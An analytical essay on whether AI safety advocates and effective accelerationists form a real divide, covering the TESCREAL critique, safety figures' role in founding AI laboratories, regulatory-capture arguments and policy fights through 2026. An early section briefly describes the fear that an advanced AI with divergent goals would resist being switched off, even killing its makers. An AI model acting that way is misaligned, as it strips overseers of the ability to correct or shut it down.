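# Costly policy commitments as evidence of a real divide between AI safety advocates and accelerationists

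## The two camps and the claim that they are one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Since 2023 two camps have fought over how governments should treat the companies trying to build them. Safety advocates, whom their opponents call "doomers", want limits on advanced AI because they fear a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster, with few legal limits, and call those who would slow it "decels". The dispute has reached Congress, the White House and American election campaigns. Some critics nonetheless think the two camps share a single ideology and agree on nearly everything except whether to fear advanced AI.

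### Safety advocates

Safety advocates most fear losing control of AI. When an ordinary program malfunctions, engineers switch it off and repair it. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* explains that many in the field doubt this would work on an advanced AI, because a system whose goals differed from its makers' would not want to be switched off and might kill them to prevent it. "Alignment" means giving an AI goals that people would endorse. Safety advocates think alignment research is falling behind the research that makes AI more capable, so they want to slow the capabilities research.

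Much of the camp grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible by reasoning from evidence. The movement began with global poverty, but by 2019 its leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century, according to Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. The worry has since spread well beyond the movement, and people can share it without sharing the movement's other views.

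The safety camp's best-known figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. He believes that nobody knows how to program an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and he wants research stopped indefinitely. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill supplied much of the camp's theory. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the most eminent AI scientists, have signed its most sweeping public demand.

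Those demands vary in strength. In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. It also asked lawmakers for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures, and Fortune (2023) found Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies among the early signatories.

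In October 2025 the same institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement drew more than 134,000 signatures, and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories. Yudkowsky would go further still and back an international treaty that permits military strikes on countries that break it.

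Most of the safety camp's money comes from a few donors. The largest institutional donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. The Future of Life Institute drew its funding largely from the cryptocurrency millionaire Vitalik Buterin, according to the philosopher Émile P. Torres in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. One of the institute's founders, Jaan Tallinn, was also an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, so funding for the warnings and funding for the technology overlapped from the start.

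Anthropic blurs the line between the two camps further. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* recounts that former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded the company because they thought OpenAI too careless, and that backers from the same circles helped fund it. Anthropic now builds some of the most capable AI in the world. Brennan told the news service about parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

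### Accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took its name as a jab at effective altruism. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed who he was, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. Verdon and a colleague set out the doctrine in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. In their account, living things do this well, intelligent ones do it better, and a capitalist economy is itself a kind of intelligence that does it on a grand scale. They argue that a regulator can never see enough of so complex a system to steer it, so regulation suppresses the variety on which adaptation depends. They conclude that people should help the process along. A reader may accept the physics and still doubt that it gives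 people a duty to help.

Marc Andreessen supports similar policies but relies much less on physics to justify them. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that nearly everything good follows from growth, and that AI will save lives that slower progress would lose. He therefore calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Yet he says he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse, and he insists that machines work for people. Verdon and his colleague, by contrast, say they have no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence. Andreessen and Verdon are allies on policy, but they picture rather different futures.

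Both dismiss the risk of extinction, which Verdon has put at "zero or near zero". In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres describes a fallback argument that many accelerationists make. If a dangerous AGI did appear, they say, the best defence would be a thousand good ones, so developers should release advanced systems openly instead of leaving them to a few licensed firms.

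Accelerationists mostly want restraint from governments. In *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), Casado urged lawmakers to base AI policy on evidence and not on "existential angst". In a public conversation in June 2026, summarised by his firm in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), Andreessen put regulation, policy choices and infrastructure shortages among the main remaining obstacles to AI's benefits. His firm also backs Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Gizmodo also names OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity as backers.

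### One ideology with two faces

Torres once belonged to the transhumanist movement and now describes themself as an apostate from it. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are the best-known proponents of the view, here called the two-faces thesis, that safety advocates and accelerationists hold variants of one ideology. On this view, both camps expect AGI to decide humanity's future and hope it will help civilisation spread into space. They disagree about how dangerous it is to try to build AGI and how soon to do so, which Torres calls a family dispute.

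Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, makes a related argument in *Effective obfuscation* that both camps assume AGI is imminent and that their debate distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

Gebru and Torres's name for the ideology is TESCREAL, an acronym of seven movements which they believe drive the race to AGI. In rough order of appearance these are:

- Transhumanism: using technology to enhance human bodies and minds, perhaps without limit.
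- Extropianism: a libertarian branch of transhumanism that looks forward to "posthuman" minds and life in space.
- Singularitarianism: the expectation that people will before long create a superhuman intelligence, after which change will outrun human understanding.
- Cosmism: the hope that humans will merge with their machines and remake the cosmos.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to train people in better reasoning and decisions.
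- Effective altruism: the attempt to do the most good by reason and evidence.
- Longtermism: the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Effective accelerationism has no letter of its own. Torres treats it, like "doomerism", as a variety of what the acronym already covers.

These critics describe a difference of valence, in which both sides hold the same picture of the future and differ only on whether to expect good or ill from it. Suppose two sisters believe a preacher who says the world will end in June, and one rejoices while the other weeps. They agree about what will happen, and each disagrees far more with a neighbour who thinks the preacher is a fraud than with her sister. The term comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who used "valence" for the forces that attract people to desirable things and repel them from undesirable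 ones (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013).

The political scientist Donald Stokes distinguished valence issues from position issues in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963). On a valence issue, everyone wants the same condition, such as prosperity or honest government, and parties compete to persuade voters that they will deliver it. On a position issue, people want different things. Stokes's examples include prohibition and civil liberties.

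This distinction offers a way to test the two-faces thesis. If both camps want the same flourishing civilisation and disagree only about the safest way to reach it, AGI is a valence issue between them. If some accelerationists would be content with a future without human beings, and safety advocates would not, AGI is a position issue and the camps' resemblance is shallow. The camps' own statements offer support for both readings. Verdon has said that he and the effective altruists "both care about civilization and the benefit of all", while an early e/acc website, quoted by Religion News Service, professed "no affinity for biological humans". Torres replies that prominent longtermists also look forward to posthuman successors.

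### The policy fights since 2023

The argument began with open letters and moved on to elections and presidential orders. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) reported that by the end of 2023 Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz was describing their firm as a "one-issue" voter. Two years later the main question in Washington was preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state AI laws. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* traces how President Trump pressed for preemption, then softened his position as the midterm elections approached. Anton Leicht wrote in *Failing the Future* in the spring of 2026 that accelerationists were slowly losing ground and needed to moderate.

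- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urges a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, publishes a statement acknowledging that AI poses a risk of extinction.
- June 2023: Andreessen tells Fortune (2023) that a "hysterical freakout" has reached Washington and Brussels.
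- 16 October 2023: Andreessen publishes his manifesto.
- 25 October 2023: The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice, in a joint letter on AI licensing, ask for three new US policies.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and takes him back within a week; many commentators read this as a defeat for the safety side.
- December 2023: Horowitz announces that his firm will support or oppose candidates according to their stance on technology alone.
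- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches with a plan to spend more than $100 million on the 2026 midterms; its first target is Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute releases its call to prohibit superintelligence.
- December 2025: After Congress declines to bar the states from regulating AI for ten years, Trump attempts the same by executive order.
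- March 2026: Trump accepts some regulation, with gestures towards child safety and household electricity prices.
- April 2026: A man throws a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemn the attack, and Andreessen holds them responsible for it.
- November 2026: The United States holds the midterm elections for which Leading the Future raised its money.

The camps' opposition in these fights does not refute the critics, because people who share a goal can still fight bitterly over whether a way of reaching it is safe. Suppose two drivers want to reach the same town by the same bridge. If one thinks the bridge is sound and the other thinks it is about to fall, the second will block the road to stop the first from crossing.

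Proof that both camps are sincere would not show that their worldviews differ, either. Ethan Zuckerman, who shares Gebru and Torres's low opinion of both camps, grants in Prospect that each sincerely believes what it preaches. But two sincere people can share a worldview, and a lobbyist can feign a difference for pay. Talk is weak evidence of either sincerity or a difference in worldview. Conduct may be better evidence, especially when a person gives up money, a career or an ally, acts consistently from one issue to the next, or limits their own interests. The remaining question is which conduct would distinguish a real divide from a difference of valence.

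## The case that there is no real divide

Critics who deny that the divide is real make three arguments. The first is that the two camps share a worldview. The second is that safety advocates, whatever they believed at the time, helped start the race they now want to stop. The third is that companies that warn of catastrophe profit from doing so. Critics often combine these arguments, sometimes in a single article, but each rests on different evidence and amounts to a different accusation.

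### The shared worldview

Torres made the worldview argument most fully in Truthdig at the end of 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Altman. Torres asks readers to imagine a map of ideologies five feet square. Accelerationism and effective altruism are about an inch apart on it, and from five steps back they seem to be in the same place. Both are about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and disinformation. Torres mainly uses "effective altruism" to mean its longtermist wing, since many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI.

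Torres calls the camps' disagreements over danger and regulation "not trivial". But much of the disagreement over regulation follows from the disagreement over danger, because regulating a harmless technology would only delay its benefits.

Torres argues that the two camps are very close because both hope civilisation will grow enormously if nothing goes wrong. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that if future people are well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, and he uses this to make a moral case for settling space. He also worries about falling populations and technological stagnation, and suggests that AGI could make up for a shortage of researchers. Verdon and his colleagues want interstellar transport and policies that raise the population, and they too call stagnation more dangerous than growth.

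Both camps even use the same measure of progress, the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Verdon says that accelerating effectively means climbing this scale. An appendix to Ord's *The Precipice* adds a fourth level, a civilisation that uses the energy of the entire universe. Ord puts humanity's present consumption at about 12 trillion watts and the fourth level at about 4 × 10^46 watts, which is more than 10^33 times as much. Torres reads the appendix as an ambition. That is partly an inference, since Ord could extend the scale without wanting humanity to climb it, but it fits what he says elsewhere about humanity's long-term potential.

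Torres's claim that longtermists, too, look forward to posthuman successors rests on the philosophers' own writings. Ord thinks that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential. Bostrom goes further and says that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. But he also counts it a catastrophe if machines without consciousness replace people. Verdon and his colleague likewise call the loss of all consciousness the worst possible outcome. On this reading, both camps are loyal to minds in general rather than to *Homo sapiens* in particular.

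The argument is weaker on what each camp wants to maximise. Torres says that effective accelerationists want to maximise energy use, while longtermists want to maximise value, which many of them understand as total pleasant experience. Torres then suggests that using the most energy may be the best way to create the most value. Perhaps it would be for a long time, but a galaxy full of miserable minds could use as much energy as a galaxy full of happy ones. A longtermist would strongly prefer the happy galaxy, but an accelerationist who took the thermodynamics literally would have no reason to.

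Torres also thinks the camps' ordinary politics are alike, since both are libertarian and favour capitalism and growth, and longtermists merely make an exception for AGI and a few other dangerous technologies. Some of the best evidence for this comes from safety advocates themselves. When someone on Twitter asked what to call people who were "e/acc" about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, answered "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, called himself a doomer and "basically e/acc on literally everything" except attempts to build human-level AI. Two posts cannot establish what a whole camp believes.

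Gebru and Torres made a larger historical claim in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, that transhumanism connects two waves of eugenics. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, while a second wave, from the 1990s, hoped to do it within a single generation through genetic engineering. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the same paper, Julian Huxley named transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

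Gebru and Torres find that the seven movements still share members, rich patrons, and a story about the end of history that offers both a paradise and a doomsday. They also find discriminatory attitudes in common, above all a preoccupation with IQ. For example, they cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system that took points away from a candidate with an IQ of 100. Their claim concerns the people who set the goals and supply the money for AGI, not everyone who works on it, and they accept that many researchers have never heard of these views.

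Gebru and Torres describe AGI's utopia and its apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. In *Superintelligence*, for example, Bostrom argues that doom is the default outcome if a superintelligence has the wrong goals, yet he still wants people to build one with the right goals. The prospect of paradise thus gives people a reason to build AGI, and the risk of doom gives them a reason to let only a careful few do it. Gebru and Torres think nobody should build it at all. They recommend systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test against that purpose. A system meant to do every job can't be tested this way. Their example is Galactica, a Meta model advertised as able to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got authoritative-sounding nonsense out of it.

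This recommendation explains why Torres's map places people who want AGI soon close to people who want it later. The most important question on that map is whether anyone should want AGI at all. The same people would be at opposite edges of a map based on whether the law should stop companies from training larger models this year. Torres has reason to prefer the first map, since people's ultimate goals show where they are trying to take everyone else, but the second is more useful to legislators, who vote on bills.

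Torres has continued to hold this view. *TESCREAL*, Torres's entry for an Oxford reference work, describes the movement's creed as the belief that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure its builders can control it. Nearly all the policy disagreement is about the second part, control. Someone who thinks control will take two years and someone who thinks it will take fifty can both accept the creed, but they will want opposite laws.

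In 2026 Torres told Religion News Service that the two sides now differed only on timing, since many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence in the near future and accelerationists think it is. Torres expects either course to end with the human species sidelined and then eliminated, even if all goes as planned. To someone who believes that, the speed of development matters much less than the outcome. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compared the dispute to skirmishes between religious denominations. Even Brennan, who thinks the TESCREAL label is a mistake, likened rationalists to Lutherans, who most hate a different kind of Lutheran, and told the news service that many rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are so close to his.

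Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on machine intelligence at the Australian National University, gave Religion News Service a much harsher assessment, calling the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and saying that it ignores many strands in the history of AI that do not fit it. He also blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of serious scholarly engagement with their work, saying that they use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the framework is relatively new and its use is growing. Torres added that whether it is polemical is a matter of opinion, and that people have good reason to be upset by a movement so powerful and so often racist.

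Torres's reply addresses the tone but not the missing history. AI research had military, academic and corporate sponsors long before Yudkowsky founded any organization, and a history that began with them would give ideology a smaller part. This counts heavily against the claim that seven movements drive the race to AGI, but much less against the claim that safety advocates and accelerationists resemble each other, since two groups can share beliefs without having caused much. The bundle may therefore be a fair description of some of the people now arguing about AI, even if it explains the field's history poorly.

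### Safety advocates' part in starting the race

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres looks only at what safety advocates did and argues that no group has done more to speed up AGI than the people who say it will kill everyone. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain. Torres says they popularised the idea of AGI, found the first investors, started some of the companies and went to work for others.

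Yudkowsky is the most striking case, because he began as an accelerationist. He wrote in 2000 that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help to bring it about. His institute was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Truthdig quotes its mission as "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". The investor Peter Thiel gave it more than $1.6 million, according to Globaia. In 2001 Yudkowsky also started a mailing list, SL4, whose stated topics included ways of accelerating the singularity. One of its contributors was Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. By the time Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger, he had spent years introducing ambitious people to the idea of the singularity and to each other.

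Yudkowsky did some of this through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that he, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010, when they and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build AGI. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, according to *DeepMind and Google*, which calls his lecture "an alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced the two men, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 80 interviews. At a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, Hassabis, once the second-best chess player in the world under 14, saw a chessboard and knew he could use it to approach Thiel.

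Thiel and his firm put in £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investor. Salon gives the sum as $1.85 million. Either amount is small compared with what AI companies raise today, but Metz and colleagues point out that few people were interested in AI in 2010, after half a century of disappointments. Torres claims only that without the summit DeepMind might have started later or not at all. That claim is reasonable on this evidence, though the founders already had their plan and might have found another wealthy investor.

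Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in AI companies for years. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he doubted the danger of AI until a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009. He invested in DeepMind after its first round, which by his own account gave his fund about 1% of the company, and he sat on its board. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million.

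Tallinn put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups because he was afraid and hoped to steer AI towards safety. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning because even a careful new laboratory added a competitor, which he called "proliferation". After the company declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, he said that his plan had failed. He still thought Anthropic was more careful than any rival, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work.

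OpenAI's founding followed the same pattern. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind to stay close to a technology he feared, but he lost his influence when Google bought the company. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI as an alternative. Altman, his co-founder, wrote that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million, according to Globaia. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and being "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, who had complained about the AI race, but the *New York Times* reporters also gave Yudkowsky a key part in the creation of both DeepMind and OpenAI.

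Before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3. He and some colleagues objected to the company's commercial turn after its deal with Microsoft, and tried to persuade the board to remove Altman. When this failed, Metz and colleagues report, about 15 engineers and scientists left to start Anthropic. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in the first funding round, as Anthropic announced at the time. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the richest effective altruist, led the next round, and his companies put in $500 million. Semafor's *AI industry's tight-knit leadership class reinforced* notes a 2026 report that Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, an older rival, was also an early investor.

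Each new laboratory thus began with distrust of an existing one. Musk did not trust Google with AGI, and Amodei did not trust OpenAI. Torres attributes this pattern to a common belief among safety advocates that someone will eventually build AGI, so it had better be someone careful. If several people reason this way, they will found competing laboratories, and each will give the others a reason to hurry. When Metz and colleagues put the charge of contradiction to DeepMind's founders, Suleyman rejected it, saying that the aim had never been to stop the technology, only to reduce its harms.

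How much the safety camp's help mattered depends on what would have happened without it. The case that it mattered is stronger for DeepMind than for Anthropic. When Thiel invested in DeepMind, hardly anyone else would have. By 2021 investors were chasing former OpenAI researchers, and Tallinn has said that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere. Most of the later money came from companies with no particular fear of extinction. Amazon and Google together put $6 billion into Anthropic, nearly fifty times what Tallinn's round had raised, and Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. It is much easier to believe that a few early cheques and introductions brought the race forward than that there would probably be no race at all without the doomers, as Torres suggests.

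The funding also doesn't prove that the funder and recipient agreed. Thiel paid for much of Yudkowsky's early career. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes recordings of him telling an audience in 2025 that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

### Warnings as good business

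Proponents of the commercial-interest view argue that warnings of catastrophe bring AI companies money or protection. They conclude that the warnings are made in bad faith, or at least that it doesn't matter whether they are sincere. The two previous arguments don't involve an accusation of bad faith.

The main evidence for this case is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, together with hundreds of other researchers and public figures. So did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were competing to build the most powerful AI in the world. The statement did not call for a halt to AI development, and the three men did not promise one.

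Critics on the left mostly see the warnings as advertising. A company that says its product might destroy humanity is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which does not necessarily deter investors. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel named this problem "criti-hype" in 2021, meaning criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about what its technology can do and turns them into threats. Brian Merchant applied the idea to OpenAI in a *Los Angeles Times* column in March 2023, arguing that the company's alarm about its own work also served as marketing.

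Gebru and Torres add that the warnings divert blame. According to Jaiswal, they argue that calling the pursuit of AGI a safety project lets companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while they sell unsafe products and gather power. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, accuses the companies of using the language of safety "to evade accountability". Among present-day harms, Globaia's digest lists the treatment of Kenyan workers, who earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters, and the child abuse material that researchers found in a collection of five billion images used to train popular image generators. The digest also quotes a reply that strongly supports the critics' complaint that future risks crowd out present harms. Asked about such harms, Max Tegmark, a co-founder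 of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, the other issues no longer matter.

Investors and some officials have a different theory, regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is normal and that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose that a licence to train advanced AI costs $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million could not afford to apply. The large company might sensibly campaign for the licence requirement despite the expense, because it would keep the start-up out of the market.

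But politicians can rarely say in public that they are protecting a large company from a small one. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how they get round this. Parts of the American South used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because every legal shop had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to reward them for it. The two groups didn't need to meet for this to work.

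Under this model, the details of a law can also be evidence of whose interests it serves, even when both groups support it. A ban on Sunday sales helps a bootlegger, but a law that actually stopped people from drinking on Sundays would ruin him. In AI, licensing requirements that only rich companies can meet would help the bootleggers, but a rule that binds only the largest developers, or that stops them from training new models, would hurt them.

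Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to the AI debate in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source developers. He added that some people are both, since people can earn a living by warning about AI. He predicted that the bootleggers would win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms meant to restrain the big banks left them bigger.

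Altman's Senate testimony that spring seemed to fit this argument. Two weeks before the extinction statement, he proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. That October the AI researcher Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's White House adviser on AI, made a similar accusation, saying that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

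These accusers also had interests. Andreessen's firm invests in the start-ups that a licensing system might exclude, and Meta was giving away its models when LeCun spoke. Yandle's model fits a campaign against regulation as well as one for it, since sincere libertarians can be the Baptists and companies that want no rules can be the bootleggers. On either side, having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false.

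The two forms of the commercial-interest view are also hard to reconcile. A company that uses the warnings as advertising should want everyone to hear them and no government to act on them, whereas a company that uses them to seek capture needs costly government action. Altman's request for a licensing agency looks more like an attempt at capture, while the extinction statement, which proposed no rules, looks more like advertising.

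The extinction statement also looks like something a frightened person would sign. It required little of its signatories, so a sincere executive and a cynical one would both have been glad to sign it. The contrast with the pause letter is more suggestive. None of the three heads had signed that letter, though it was addressed to laboratories like theirs. When Semafor asked why Anthropic had not signed, its co-founder Jack Clark said that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Amodei signed the extinction statement within weeks. An executive may sign for himself what his company will not, and a person can fear extinction and still think a six-month pause useless, but the three men signed only the document that required nothing of them.

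### Why the arguments stand or fall separately

The three arguments against a real divide are independent, since each can apply to a person when the other two do not. A philosopher might hope that posthuman minds will settle the galaxy and fear that a careless laboratory will ruin that future, but never have given an AI company money, advice or a recruit. Only the worldview argument applies to her. An investor might dismiss talk of settling the galaxy but fund a laboratory because he trusts its founders to be careful. He has helped to speed up the race without sharing the worldview or expecting to profit from the warnings. An executive might think AGI is centuries away but sign a statement about extinction because it is good marketing. He has a commercial motive but doesn't share the worldview, and his company may be too weak to speed up the race.

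None of these arguments implies another, so a reply to one doesn't refute the others. Proof that Altman sincerely worries about extinction would badly damage the advertising theory as applied to him. But it wouldn't weaken the worldview argument, and might even support it, since Torres thinks these people believe in their apocalypse as firmly as in their utopia. Similarly, proof that Anthropic would have raised its money without Tallinn would weaken the argument from effect but wouldn't show what Tallinn hopes for.

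The arguments also reach different conclusions. Torres argues that the two camps are one. Andreessen, who uses the capture theory, clearly thinks that he and the doomers are enemies, and the Baptists in his theory are sincere by definition. He denies that the executives who join them really oppose AI. His theory can explain why a company might warn about its own product, but it cannot show that accelerationists and safety advocates share an ideology.

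A critic who uses several of the arguments at once therefore has to say which applies to whom. If a founder warns of extinction because he believes a quasi-religious story about the future, he is not doing it merely to sell software. Torres partly avoids the problem by separating the profit motive from the ideological one. In an earlier essay for Truthdig, they wrote that Microsoft and Google were pursuing profit when they paid for AGI research, but that profit was "only part of the picture" and that the ideology explained why anyone had set out to build AGI in the first place. This works well enough for a company whose investors seek profit while its founders are driven by the ideology, but it is harder to apply to one man, such as Altman, who may have both motives.

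## The case for a real divide

The argument that the two camps are one requires them to expect the same future. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, argues in Segan's interview *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars* that many of them don't. He said that techno-optimists such as Andreessen want to go fast because they don't think AI is that big a deal, whereas safety advocates expect a general intelligence that might kill everyone. If Shear is right, "difference of valence" is the wrong description of that quarrel, because the two sides disagree about what will happen, not only about whether to welcome it.

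Much of what Andreessen has said fits this. He made his name on the internet and co-created the Mosaic web browser, which became the foundation of Netscape (Stratechery, *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*). His firm's summaries of his interviews present AI as another technology like the internet. In a podcast with James Ellis, he explains why AI is "best understood as code" and likens the worries about it to earlier debates over nuclear technology (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, Malice and Andreessen (2026) discussed the decades since the birth of the commercial internet, and Andreessen predicted that AI would expand what people can do rather than replace them.

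But in his manifesto he also predicts an "intelligence takeoff" and looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more and eventually the settlement of other planets, which would be much bigger changes than the internet brought.

Brennan thinks that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share much of their picture of the future, and that their quarrel depends on several assumptions they both hold: human minds are not unique, the future will very soon become very strange, AI is among the technologies that will do most to shape it, and intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little until someone has to explain American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, equal laws and the right to criticise those in power.

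This list is hard to reconcile with Shear's description of Andreessen, since someone who expects the future to become very strange very quickly, largely because of AI, must think AI is a big deal. Still, Republicans and Democrats really do disagree, and a peasant who concluded that it doesn't matter which party wins would be wrong.

Shear sorts people by their answers to a series of questions, and accelerationists don't all give the same answers. People who doubt that present methods lead to general intelligence regard AI as an ordinary technology and find talk of doomsday absurd. Others think these methods will produce a machine as clever as a person but doubt that it could improve itself far beyond that. They expect upheaval but no great danger, since humanity has always lived among human-level minds. Those who think both steps are possible disagree about whether it would matter if the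 resulting machine had no use for us. Safety advocates think this would be the end of the world. The original e/accs, as Shear describes them, thought of the machine as humanity's child and didn't mind if it replaced us.

Shear puts Andreessen's techno-optimists in the first group and calls them "techno-pessimists" because they expect so little of AI. He says some of them are closer in their beliefs about AI to left-wing critics of big tech, who also think it is fairly ordinary and want to regulate it like Facebook. But he says effective altruists and the original e/accs are "mostly the same people", and he calls Yudkowsky the first e/acc.

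If Segan's interviewee is right, the worldview argument holds for Verdon's founding circle but not for Andreessen. Even for Verdon's circle, it damages the case for a real divide less than it seems to. Shear thinks the founders of e/acc differ from safety advocates only on whether human extinction would be bad, and people who disagree about that want different things. But Shear is a self-described doomer characterising his opponents, and Verdon's own statements are milder, since he puts the risk of extinction near zero.

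The meaning of the "e/acc" label has also changed. Prominent investors, including Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added it to their usernames. Shear is confident that such investors don't want a machine that kills everyone. They like technology and dislike regulation, and he thinks they have so much more influence than Verdon that e/acc has become techno-optimism. A critic who judges everyone who later adopted the label by its founding texts will attribute to many of them a cosmology they have never considered.

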